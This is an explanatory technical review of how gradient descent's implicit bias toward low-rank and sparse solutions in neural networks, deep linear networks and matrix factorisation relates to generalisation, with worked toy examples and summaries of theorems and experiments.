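# Low-dimensional structure found by gradient descent in neural networks, and whether it explains generalisation

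## The puzzle, and what "low-dimensional" means

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. Training chooses values for them from examples, such as photographs that people have already sorted into classes. A loss function scores how badly the network's outputs fit those examples, and gradient descent lowers the score in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss climbs fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

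new weights = old weights − (step size) × (gradient of the loss)

In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, hence "stochastic" gradient descent, or SGD.

A network is trained on examples so that it will do well on new ones. The training error is the share of training examples the network gets wrong, and the test error is the share of new examples from the same source that it gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. A network generalises well when its training error is low and the gap is small.

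Classical statistical learning theory ties the gap to capacity, meaning how flexibly the whole family of functions open to the learner can fit arbitrary labels. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain that the theory's central theorem guarantees a small gap on any data source, given enough examples, if and only if the family has finite capacity. The guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller.

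Modern networks don't match this picture well. Many are over-parameterised, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than they need to fit the training set exactly. They often do fit it exactly, yet still predict well on new data. One family of explanations holds that gradient descent settles on simple solutions, even though the loss doesn't explicitly reward simplicity. "Simple" might mean weight matrices with few independent directions, functions that respond to few features of the input, or models that can be stored in a small file. Researchers disagree about how far such a preference exists and how much it explains.

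### The random-label experiment

The modern debate starts with an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so a frog might be labelled a truck. They then trained ordinary image classifiers on the random labels with the settings used for the correct ones. The table gives their results without explicit regularisation, meaning additions to training that discourage complicated solutions. Random guessing scores 10%.

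| Network | Weights | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Alexnet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
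| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The small Inception network has about 33 weights per photograph, and it memorised all 50,000 random labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For their CIFAR10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

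Only the labels differ between the two runs, so any limit on the gap that depends only on the family of functions is the same for both. The Inception network's gap on random labels is 90 percentage points, so a valid limit must also allow 90 points on the true labels, where the actual gap is 14. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that considering only the functions training can reach, the network's effective capacity, doesn't avoid this problem, because the same training procedure reached functions that fit random labels.

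Explicit regularisation does not make the classical account work either. Random cropping of the images and weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, regularisers added about 18 points, but without any of them the network still scored 59.80%, where guessing scores 0.1%. Most of the regularised networks could still fit random labels, though Alexnet with weight decay failed to converge.

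The result does not prove that big families generalise badly or that the classical theorem is wrong. The theorem guarantees success on every possible data source, and a family too rich for that guarantee may still do very well on particular sources. Data with random labels also still has structure, because the photographs themselves are unchanged. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments in which networks were trained first on random labels and then on fresh images. The first round of training sometimes helped with the second, and sometimes hurt because the later layers had become too specialised. A network that has only memorised can therefore still pick up regularities in its inputs, so structure in the weights is not enough to show that a network generalises.

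The experiment shows that something besides capacity explains why one run generalises and the other doesn't. The labels are part of the explanation, and another part may be which of the many perfect fits training reaches.

### One equation in two unknowns

That choice arises in models far simpler than neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reproduces the main effects with a degree-150 polynomial whose higher-order terms are penalised more heavily. The polynomial fits simple data sensibly and can also fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, a long-established statistical method, behaves much like the networks when fitted to CIFAR10 with partly corrupted labels.

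An even smaller case shows the mechanism. Take a model with two weights, x and y, and one training example, with input (1, 2) and correct answer 5. The model predicts x + 2y, so a perfect fit means

x + 2y = 5.

Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, among them (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 2.5). Each is an interpolating solution, a setting of the weights that fits every training example. With the loss ½(x + 2y − 5)², the gradient is

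(x + 2y − 5) × (1, 2).

The bracket is a single number, the current error, so every update is a multiple of the training input (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with step size 0.1, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75). They never leave the line through the origin in the direction (1, 2), which contains only one solution. The error halves at each step, so the weights approach that solution, (1, 2).

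The point (1, 2) is also the shortest solution, the one closest to the origin. Any other solution has the form (1, 2) + t(2, −1), and since the two directions are at right angles, its squared length is 5 + 5t², which is smallest at t = 0. The loss has no term for length. A training method's tendency to reach some interpolating solutions rather than others, when the loss does not favour any of them, is called an implicit bias. The bias depends on the starting point as well as the method. From (4, −2), the same procedure moves along the same direction and ends at (5, 0), the solution nearest to that start.

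Zhang and colleagues show more generally that if a linear model starts from zero, SGD keeps its weights a linear combination of the training inputs. When those inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits the labels, and it is the solution of smallest length. With a million weights and a thousand examples, SGD searches only a thousand-dimensional space.

The shortest solution is not necessarily a good one. For a new input, (1, 0), the toy model predicts 1 with the solution (1, 2), 5 with (5, 0) and 0 with (0, 2.5), and all three fit the training example. If the right answer is always five times the first input, the shortest solution, (1, 2), is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that a shorter solution can also have a higher test error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The shortest exact fit to the raw images had a length of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After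 a wavelet transform of the images, the length rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. They concluded that minimum length is "only a very small piece of the generalization story".

### Lazy and rich training

Writing a model's weights in a different form can change its implicit bias without changing the set of functions it can represent. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) wrote each weight of a linear model as a difference of two squares. In the toy example, x = a² − b² and y = c² − d², and all four weights start at the same value α. The model still predicts x + 2y. They proved that with a very large α, gradient descent (in the limit of tiny steps) again reaches the shortest solution. With a very small α, it reaches the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, the ℓ1 norm, which favours zeros. Here that solution is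 (0, 2.5), whose sum is 2.5, compared with 3 for the shortest solution, (1, 2).

For values of α in between, their formula gives about (1.00, 2.00) at α = 10, (0.92, 2.04) at α = 1, (0.16, 2.42) at α = 0.1 and (0.016, 2.49) at α = 0.01. The solution depends on α because a squared weight grows at a rate proportional to its current size. From a tiny start, both x and y grow exponentially, but y has twice the growth rate because its input is twice as large, so it accounts for nearly the whole answer before x has grown much. From a large start, the squares hardly change in proportion to their size, so x and y grow in a fixed ratio of 1 to 2, as they would in an ordinary linear model.

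Large and small starting weights produce the same contrast in real networks. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) introduced the term lazy training for when a network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting weights. The weights barely move, the internal features stay as they were at the random start, and training amounts to linear regression on fixed features. In rich training, the features adapt to the task. Chizat and colleagues trained a network on data generated by a smaller one with three neurons. With small starting weights, the larger network's neurons turned towards the three true directions, but with large ones they hardly moved, although the training loss fell almost to zero in both cases. In 100 dimensions, the test error grew with the size of the starting weights. Convolutional networks for image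 recognition also did worse as they became lazier, and ended up no better than some linear methods.

Lazy training also has an implicit bias, since it finds the solution nearest to initialisation, as measured by its fixed features. But gradient descent has to be in the rich regime to discover which few directions matter in a task.

### Where the low dimension sits

"Low-dimensional" can describe several different objects, and a finding about one does not automatically carry over to another.

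- **Weight matrices.** Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and that matrix may act in only a few independent directions.
- **Dependence on the input.** A multi-index target is a function of many input variables that really depends on only a few linear combinations of them. A network that learns such a target may come to ignore all other directions. In the rich regime, according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, the first layer's weights grow mainly within the subspace that matters.
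- **The internal representation.** For each input a layer produces a list of activations, one per neuron. Over a whole dataset these lists may lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons.
- **The path of training.** The weights may travel through only a small part of the space open to them, as they do along a single line in the two-weight example.

If the first matrix acts in only r directions, the function can depend on at most r combinations of the inputs. But a network whose function depends on only two inputs can still use every direction in its later layers if that function is complicated. And a one-dimensional training path can end at a solution, such as (1, 2), that uses every input.

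A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along a particular set of perpendicular directions. The matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) sends (1, 1) to (4, 4) and (1, −1) to (2, −2), so its singular values are 4 and 2. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, and the effective rank is the number that are not negligibly small. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. The Schatten quasi-norm is based on the sum of their p-th powers for some p below 1 ("quasi" because it fails one of the axioms for a norm). As p goes to zero, each non-zero singular value contributes close to 1 to this sum, so the sum approaches the rank.

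| | Rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) | Rows (2.01, 1.99) and (1.99, 2.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 4 and 2 | 4 and 0.02 |
| Rank | 2 | 2 |
| Nuclear norm | 6 | 4.02 |
| Schatten quasi-norm, p = 0.5 | 3.41 | 2.14 |
| Schatten quasi-norm, p = 0.01 | 2.02 | 1.98 |
| Entropy of the singular values | 0.64 | 0.03 |

Both matrices have rank 2, but the one on the right is very close to a rank-1 matrix. Rank doesn't capture this difference, so people who measure trained networks prefer a graded quantity. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) uses the entropy in the last row, which treats the singular values, divided by their sum, as probabilities. It is 0 when only one value is nonzero and, for two values, 0.69 when they are equal. The nuclear norm is the ℓ1 norm of the singular values, so a preference for a small nuclear norm tends to push singular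 values to zero, just as a preference for a small ℓ1 norm does with weights.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The first claim is that training finds simple solutions. We can prove or disprove this mathematically for models simple enough to solve, such as the equation x + 2y = 5. For real networks, we have to measure ranks, representations and training paths. Even strong evidence for this claim would not show whether simplicity helps networks generalise.

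The claim that networks generalise *because* their solutions are simple is much harder to test. Yunis repeated the random-label experiment and found that inner layers had low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. The claim predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if orderly labels produced both the low rank and the good predictions, without the rank contributing to generalisation. More informative experiments change how simple a solution is while keeping its fit to the training data fixed, or replace gradient descent with random sampling of weights that fit the data.

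Theorems help here when they include an assumption about the data. Woodworth and colleagues note that if only r of d inputs matter, the solution found from a small initialisation needs on the order of r log d examples, while the one found from a large initialisation needs on the order of d. The first needs fewer because the true function is itself sparse. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links an individual model's simplicity to good generalisation in the way classical theory does for whole families of models, and they add that what counts as simple depends on the language of description. Wilson is more satisfied, and thinks decades-old theory already supports combining a flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions. Wilson and Sterkenburg's group disagree less about the mathematics than about whether the assumption that real data favour simple models still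 needs explaining.

The remaining claim is that a generalisation bound, a proved upper limit on test error, can give a numerical guarantee of good performance. The evidence for this claim is the value of the bound, which is useful only if it is below the error rate of random guessing. Even a tight bound may not explain why a network performs well, since the network can be easy to compress but accurate for another reason, such as an architecture that suits photographs.

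## Theorems in solvable models: matrix factorisation and deep linear networks

The clearest proofs that gradient descent finds simple solutions concern a model that is barely a neural network. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another and does nothing else:

output = W_N × … × W₂ × W₁ × input

A linear network has no non-linear function between its layers, so the layers multiply into a single matrix W. Unlike in an ordinary network, adding layers doesn't let it compute anything new. If depth changes the outcome of training here, the cause must be the path gradient descent takes through the weights. Fitting a linear network amounts to matrix factorisation, which means finding an unknown matrix by adjusting the factors of a product. This is the matrix version of the model that Woodworth and colleagues built from squared weights. Experiments on matrix factorisation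 led researchers to a conjecture about norms that turned out to be false.

### One mode at a time

A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.1 is a sum of three modes. Each mode takes one direction of the input to one direction of the output, and its singular value is its strength. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how a two-layer linear network learns such a matrix when the input directions are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the modes. The modes then have no effect on one another, and each comes down to two weights, a in one layer and b in the other. The network's current strength for the mode is s = ab, the target strength is σ, and the loss is ½(σ − ab)². Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

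da/dt = b(σ − ab) and db/dt = a(σ − ab).

Each weight moves at a speed proportional to the other. The difference a² − b² never changes, so weights that start small and nearly equal stay nearly equal. Setting a = b and applying the product rule gives

ds/dt = (a² + b²)(σ − s) = 2s(σ − s).

This is logistic growth. While s is small it grows exponentially at rate 2σ, and it levels off as it approaches σ. From a starting strength s₀, it reaches half of σ at time

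ln(σ/s₀ − 1) / (2σ).

With s₀ = 0.001, the mode of strength 3 is half learned at about time 1.3, the mode of strength 1 at 3.5 and the mode of strength 0.1 at 23. At time 10 the learned strengths are 3.00, 1.00 and 0.007. The learned matrix then has rank three but an effective rank of two. This happens even though the loss has no term for rank.

Saxe and colleagues also trained networks from small, random starting weights. The task had 32 input patterns, each with 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. The formula matched the learning curves reasonably well, and also matched those of a network with a non-linear function (tanh) in its hidden layer. They cautioned that the agreement for the non-linear network probably depends on the problem.

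### Small starts and deeper products

The order of learning depends on the size of the starting weights and on the number of layers. With N equal weights per mode, s is the N-th power of one weight, and the same calculation gives

ds/dt = N · s^(2 − 2/N) · (σ − s).

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) proved a more general form in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*. For a wide class of losses, and for layers that start out balanced in size, each singular value of the product changes at a speed proportional to its size raised to the power 2 − 2/N, multiplied by N and by the strength of the loss gradient in that mode's direction. The table applies the formula to the three modes.

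| Layers | Starting strength | Time to half, σ = 3 | Time to half, σ = 1 | Time to half, σ = 0.1 | Weak mode's share of its target when the σ = 1 mode is 99% learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 99% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 23 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 58 | 0.006% |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3.1 | 9.1 | 81 | 1.4% |

With one layer, the speed doesn't depend on s, so all modes arrive together and the matrix never passes through a low-rank stage. With two layers, a mode takes roughly ln(1/s₀)/(2σ) to start growing noticeably. It then rises from 1% to 99% of its target in about 4.6/σ, regardless of s₀. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the pauses between modes without changing how long each rise takes.

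Adding a third layer makes gradient descent learn small singular values even more slowly. The effect is clearest for singular values of similar size, such as 1 and 0.9, when both start from 0.00001. When the larger one is half learned, the smaller has reached 26% of its target in a two-layer product but only 0.7% in a three-layer one. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) proved in a related setting that deeper products depend much less on how small the initial weights are, and concluded that the bias towards low rank is more likely to appear at the weight sizes used in practice.

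### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In these examples the loss covers the whole target matrix, so the learned matrix has low rank only temporarily, and by time 50 the two-layer network has learned the weak mode as well. The path gradient descent takes has a lasting effect when more than one matrix fits the data. In matrix completion, the training set is a few known entries of a matrix, such as the ratings that some users have given to some films, and the test is to predict the rest. Matrix sensing is more general, because each measurement is a weighted sum of the entries.

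In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues simulated matrix sensing, recovering a 50 × 50 symmetric matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements. A symmetric matrix of that size has 1,275 free entries. They wrote the unknown as X = UUᵀ, where U was also 50 × 50, so the factorisation did not limit the rank. Gradient descent on U, started near zero, still reconstructed the matrix well, while gradient descent on X itself did not. The solutions reached through U had nearly the smallest nuclear norm that the measurements allowed.

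They considered gradient flow from a full-rank starting matrix multiplied by a scale α. They conjectured that if the final matrix converges to a limit as α shrinks to zero, and this limit fits the measurements, then it has the smallest nuclear norm of all fitting matrices of the form UUᵀ. A proof would have been valuable because earlier work had shown that when the true matrix has low rank and there are enough measurements, it is the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm.

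Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplying them doesn't matter. One choice of coordinates then makes all of them diagonal, and the problem reduces to a list of numbers, each the square of a weight. The nuclear norm of such a list is its ℓ1 norm, which gradient descent minimises when the weights start very small. When the matrices don't commute, the result of taking steps along them depends on the order of the steps, and the proof fails. They expected this dependence to vanish when the weights start very small.

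They had good numerical evidence for the conjecture. They tried 150,000 completion problems for 3 × 3 matrices, covering 15 patterns of known entries and ten values for each entry, and dropped those with no valid completion. From small initial values, gradient flow came within numerical error of the smallest nuclear norm. A run on MovieLens, a public set of about 100,000 film ratings, fitted the conjecture less well. Gradient descent reached a nuclear norm of 8,876 and a test error of 0.263, while the solution of smallest nuclear norm, 8,391, had a higher test error of 0.288. They thought such gaps in norm might come from initial values that were not small enough, from numerical error, or from a flaw in the conjecture, which they expected to hold "perhaps with some additional technical conditions or corrections".

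### Doubts about norms

Arora and colleagues extended the proof for commuting measurements to products of any number of matrices, and found that the solution had the smallest nuclear norm at every depth. But when they completed random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 from few entries, products of three or four matrices were much more accurate than products of two. The commuting case was evidently too special to show the effect of depth.

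Arora and colleagues ruled out the idea that gradient flow minimises a Schatten quasi-norm whose p shrinks with depth, which would bring it closer to counting rank. In their example, gradient flow ends at a matrix with 1, 1, 0, …, 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The measurements don't constrain the two entries that link the first two rows and columns, so setting both to any ε between 0 and 1 fits just as well. The first two singular values become 1 + ε and 1 − ε. Their sum is still 2, but the sum of their square roots falls, to 1.93 for ε = 0.5, so gradient flow hasn't minimised the quasi-norm with p = 1/2. It doesn't minimise rank either, since ε = 1 gives a fitting matrix of rank 1 and gradient flow ends at rank 2. The proof assumes that training starts from an exact multiple of the identity matrix, not from random weights.

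Arora and colleagues then compared gradient descent with the solution of smallest nuclear norm over a range of training-set sizes. When many entries were known, both recovered the true matrix. When fewer were known, gradient descent found matrices with a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm, and the difference grew with depth. The experiments behind the conjecture mostly could not tell these solutions apart, because low rank and low nuclear norm go together when data are plentiful. Arora and colleagues suspected that no single norm or quasi-norm could describe gradient descent's bias, and that understanding it would require studying the path of training.

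### A matrix whose norms all grow without limit

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) support the title's claim with a 2 × 2 matrix in which three entries are known. Its rows are (w, 1) and (1, 0), and only w is free.

| w | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.10 | 10.20 | 1.06 |
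| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the effective rank, which Razin and Cohen define as e raised to the entropy of the singular values. Any norm stays small only if w stays bounded, and the nuclear norm and other Schatten norms are smallest at w = 0. But to bring the effective rank down, w has to go to infinity.

Under gradient flow on two or more balanced layers, the determinant of the product matrix never changes sign, and this sets the direction of training. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the determinant is the top-left entry, w, times the bottom-right entry, minus the product of the other two. Suppose it is positive at the start. As the loss falls, the top-right and bottom-left entries approach 1, so their product does too. To keep the determinant positive, w times the bottom-right entry must exceed that product. Since the bottom-right entry is shrinking towards 0, w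 has to grow. By the time the loss is down to 0.0001, w must be above 68. As the loss goes to zero, every norm and quasi-norm of the matrix goes to infinity and its effective rank falls to its lower limit of 1.

A random initialisation has a positive determinant with probability one half, however small the weights are, so changing their scale doesn't avoid the problem. The theorem doesn't cover initialisations with a negative determinant. It also assumes that the loss reaches zero, which Razin and Cohen proved for two layers starting from a multiple of the identity and observed in experiments at other depths. A similar result holds if the bottom-right entry is a small ε instead of 0. The norms then stop growing at a finite size, which increases as ε shrinks.

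Razin and Cohen suggested thinking of the bias as rank minimisation, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) repeats the suggestion. Their example also shows that low rank can be a poor guide to the missing entry, w. The three known entries are all 0 or 1, but the learned prediction for w grows for as long as training lasts.

### Greedy low-rank learning

Gunasekar and colleagues' conjecture applies only when the learned matrix converges to a limit, so the 2 × 2 case doesn't strictly refute it. Li and colleagues found a counterexample that meets this condition and described what gradient descent does instead.

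When all the weights are tiny, the loss is nearly linear in the learned matrix X, and gradient flow acts like power iteration, which finds a matrix's dominant direction by repeatedly multiplying by that matrix. One direction outgrows the rest exponentially, so X becomes nearly rank 1 while it is still small. It then grows until it is close to the best available rank-1 matrix. If that matrix fits the data, training is over. If it doesn't, training is near a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction that would raise the rank. After a pause, gradient flow leaves along the steepest such direction and moves towards a rank-2 matrix. This movement from one saddle to the next is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

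Li and colleagues compared this with an explicit procedure, greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start from the zero matrix.
2. Find the direction in which adding a rank-1 piece lowers the loss fastest, and add a tiny piece in that direction.
3. Run gradient descent on factors that allow only the present rank, until it stops.
4. If the result minimises the loss over all allowed matrices, finish. Otherwise go back to step 2 and allow one more rank.

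They proved that gradient flow from a vanishingly small start follows the rank-1 phase of this procedure if one direction is strictly the steepest. If the rank-1 phase ends in a perfect fit, gradient flow ends there too. For the later phases, they proved the match under a further assumption about how the path approaches each saddle. They also ran a numerical test on a random 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries known. In all 20 runs, the path of ordinary gradient descent moved closer to that of the greedy procedure as the starting weights were made smaller.

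Their counterexample is a 4 × 4 completion problem. Question marks stand for the unknown entries.

| | Known entries | Smallest nuclear norm | Found by gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ?, ?, 1, 100 | 100, 1, 1, 100 | 1, 100, 1, 100 |
| Row 2 | ?, ?, 100, ? | 1, 100, 100, 1 | 100, 10000, 100, 10000 |
| Row 3 | 1, 100, ?, ? | 1, 100, 100, 1 | 1, 100, 1, 100 |
| Row 4 | 100, ?, ?, ? | 100, 1, 1, 100 | 100, 10000, 100, 10000 |
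| Rank | | 2 | 1 |
| Nuclear norm | | 400 | 20,002 |

A rank-1 matrix fits the known entries, so gradient flow stops at rank 1, with a nuclear norm fifty times the minimum. Replacing 100 with larger numbers makes this ratio grow without limit. The rank-1 completion and the minimum-nuclear-norm completion also differ in the second row and second column, where one gives 100 and the other 10,000. Which is right depends entirely on where the matrix came from.

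The procedure is greedy, so it never reconsiders a direction it has already taken up, and Li and colleagues call it a heuristic for minimising rank. Finding the lowest possible rank is computationally hard in the worst case, as Razin and Cohen point out, so one shouldn't expect gradient descent to find it on every problem. The theorems support the weaker claim that gradient descent tends to try low ranks before high ones.

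### When low rank guarantees the right answer

The bias towards low rank leads to correct predictions if the true matrix has low rank and the measurements can distinguish one low-rank matrix from another. *Implicit Balancing and Regularization* (Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie, 2023) proves a recovery theorem for this setting. The unknown matrix X has n₁ rows, n₂ columns and rank r. The model is VWᵀ, where V and W each have k columns and k can be arbitrarily large. Gradient descent takes finite steps from random starting weights of scale α.

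- **A low-rank truth.** The measurements come, without noise, from a matrix of rank r, and how many of them the theorem needs depends on r.
- **Tiny starting weights.** The scale α must lie below a threshold that falls steeply as the matrix and the factors get larger.
- **Well-spread measurements.** For every matrix M of rank at most 2r + 1, the sum of the squared measurements of M must lie within a factor 1 ± δ of the sum of its squared entries, for some small δ. Engineers call this the restricted isometry property.

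The last condition connects low rank to correctness. If two matrices of rank r gave the same measurements, their difference would have rank at most 2r and measurements of zero, and the condition would then force the two matrices to be equal. At most one matrix of rank r can therefore fit the data, and a method that fits the data with rank r has found the true matrix. Matrix completion fails the condition, because a matrix whose only non-zero entry is in an unobserved position has rank 1 and measurements of zero. So the theorem doesn't cover film ratings, or the 2 × 2 and 4 × 4 examples.

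If the conditions hold and the steps are small enough, then with high probability gradient descent brings the relative error of VWᵀ down to at most a constant times α^0.6 (for an X of fixed size). The number of steps this takes grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Making α a thousand times smaller cuts the error bound by a factor of about 63. Many other settings of V and W fit the same measurements but give an arbitrarily large error in VWᵀ, and the theorem shows that gradient descent avoids them. Much of the proof shows that V and W stay close to balanced throughout, as a and b do in the one-mode example.

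If the measurements are random Gaussian, the theorem requires on the order of κ⁶r²(n₁ + n₂) of them, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of X. This number doesn't depend on the width k. For example, if X is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5 whose non-zero singular values are all equal, and the factors have 1,000 columns, the model has two million weights. The theorem requires some constant times 50,000 measurements, and adding columns doesn't change this. An explanation of generalisation in over-parameterised models should work this way, with the amount of data needed depending on how complicated the target is and not on the number of weights.

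But if the largest singular value is only twice the smallest, κ⁶ is 64 and the count rises to 3.2 million, more than the number of entries in the matrix. In the same example, the threshold for α contains a factor of about 2.5 × 10⁻²², whereas Arora and colleagues' experiments used starting weights of around 0.001. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues did see the error fall as a power of α in their experiments, so the method may well work far outside the range the theorem covers.

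Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, describe this as the only result available to them that formally guarantees good generalisation in matrix factorisation for gradient descent with finite steps and a conventional random initialisation. They needed it to compare gradient descent with random sampling of weights, which generalises no better than chance in very wide factorisations.

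### How far the results carry

Simon and colleagues find the same greedy bias towards low rank across many analyses of linear networks, and they list factors that strengthen it, such as weight decay and noise from small batches. But linear networks can't represent most functions of interest, and the mode-by-mode formulas depend on linearity. Saxe and colleagues expected their solutions to describe some non-linear networks early in training, because a tanh network with small weights is nearly linear. They did not expect the formulas to stay accurate once the weights were large enough for the non-linearity to matter.

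According to *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026), rigorous work has mostly dealt with shallow or linear models trained by gradient flow or on the full dataset at every step. But practitioners use small batches, early stopping and dropout, each of which can add its own bias.

Experiments just outside the solvable cases have had mixed results. Razin and Cohen replaced the matrix with a tensor, an array with more than two dimensions, whose factorisation corresponds to a particular kind of non-linear network. Gradient descent from small weights again tended to find solutions of low tensor rank. Alexander and colleagues trained two-layer factorisations of 5 × 5 matrices on 15 measurements of a rank-1 matrix, with different non-linear functions between the factors. Gradient descent generalised well with tanh, but with leaky ReLU, which leaves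 positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, it generalised less well than in the linear and tanh cases.

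## Theorems for non-linear networks: stages, weight decay and the optimiser

A deep linear network is equivalent to a single matrix, the product of its weight matrices, and the rank of that matrix measures the network's complexity. This equivalence fails when there is a non-linear function between the layers. The most common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Theorists then need another measure of simplicity and another explanation of how training finds simple solutions. Their explanations rely on small initial weights, weight decay, or the optimiser's rule for turning gradients into updates. The theorems hold under narrower conditions than those for linear networks, and the mechanisms do not all favour the same solutions.

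### Wide networks that act like narrow ones

Suppose two neurons in a hidden layer have the same incoming and outgoing weights. They compute the same output and have the same gradient, so their weights stay equal after every later step of gradient descent. A layer of 100 neurons with one such pair therefore works like a layer of 99.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) builds a theory on this kind of observation. An invariant manifold is a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so two ReLU neurons whose weights are positive multiples of each other also count as one neuron, and gradient flow preserves this. In a linear layer, it is enough for the neurons' weights to be linearly dependent, so gradient flow preserves any limit on the rank. A layer's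 effective width is the smallest number of neurons it would need to compute the same function, and it cannot increase on an invariant manifold.

Saddles have a similar nested structure. Take a network with one hidden neuron at a point where its gradient is zero. Copy it into a wider network by splitting the neuron's outgoing weight between two identical neurons. The wider network computes the same function, and its gradient is zero too. The point is usually a saddle, because the loss would fall if the second neuron broke away from the first. From small starting weights, training can then go through a saddle-to-saddle cycle like the one in matrix factorisation:

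1. The weights start near zero, which is itself a saddle. The gradient is tiny and the loss stays on a plateau.
2. One direction or one neuron outgrows the rest, so the weights leave the saddle close to an invariant manifold with one more effective unit.
3. The loss drops quickly while the network trains along that manifold, much as a narrow network would.
4. The weights approach a point that is optimal, at least locally, for that effective width. Unless it fits the data, it is the next saddle, and the cycle starts again.

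A "unit" is a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head, depending on the architecture. With each stage, linear networks gain rank, ReLU networks gain kinks, and attention models gain heads. Zhang, Saxe and Latham proved that the manifolds and the nested points of zero gradient exist in layers of all these types, at any depth. Their argument that gradient descent follows the manifolds is partly heuristic and covers only two-layer networks. Simulations of several deeper networks also showed stages.

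### Stages set by the data or by the starting weights

Something has to grow faster than everything else for the cycle to work. Zhang, Saxe and Latham found two ways for this to happen.

In linear networks the cause is the data, since stronger directions in the correlation between inputs and outputs grow faster. If the starting weights have size ε and the two strongest directions have strengths s₁ and s₂, then by the time the first has grown to about size 1, the second has reached only about

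ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

With ε = 0.001 and strengths 3 and 1, the weaker direction has grown only to 0.01 when the stronger one is learned. With strengths 1 and 0.9 it has reached 0.5, so the stages overlap. Reducing that to 0.01 would take starting weights of about 10⁻²⁰. Every neuron grows and lines up with the same direction, so the weight matrices have low rank but few zeros.

When a unit's output depends on the square of its incoming weights, differences in the starting weights make the learned weights sparse. Linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer, is an example because it multiplies key weights by query weights. The simplest equation of this type is dv/dt = v², where a weight's relative growth rate is proportional to its size. Its solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0008, the first reaches 1 at time 999, when the second is still at 0.004. Under exponential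 growth, the second would have reached 0.8 by the time the first reached 1. One unit therefore grows large while the others stay near zero.

The two causes lead to different predictions about plateaus, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirmed in simulations.

| Change | Linear network (stages from the data) | Linear self-attention (stages from the start) |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Almost no effect | Shorter plateaus |
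| Equal strengths for all directions in the data | No plateaus after the first | Shorter plateaus, but they remain |
| Larger random starting weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

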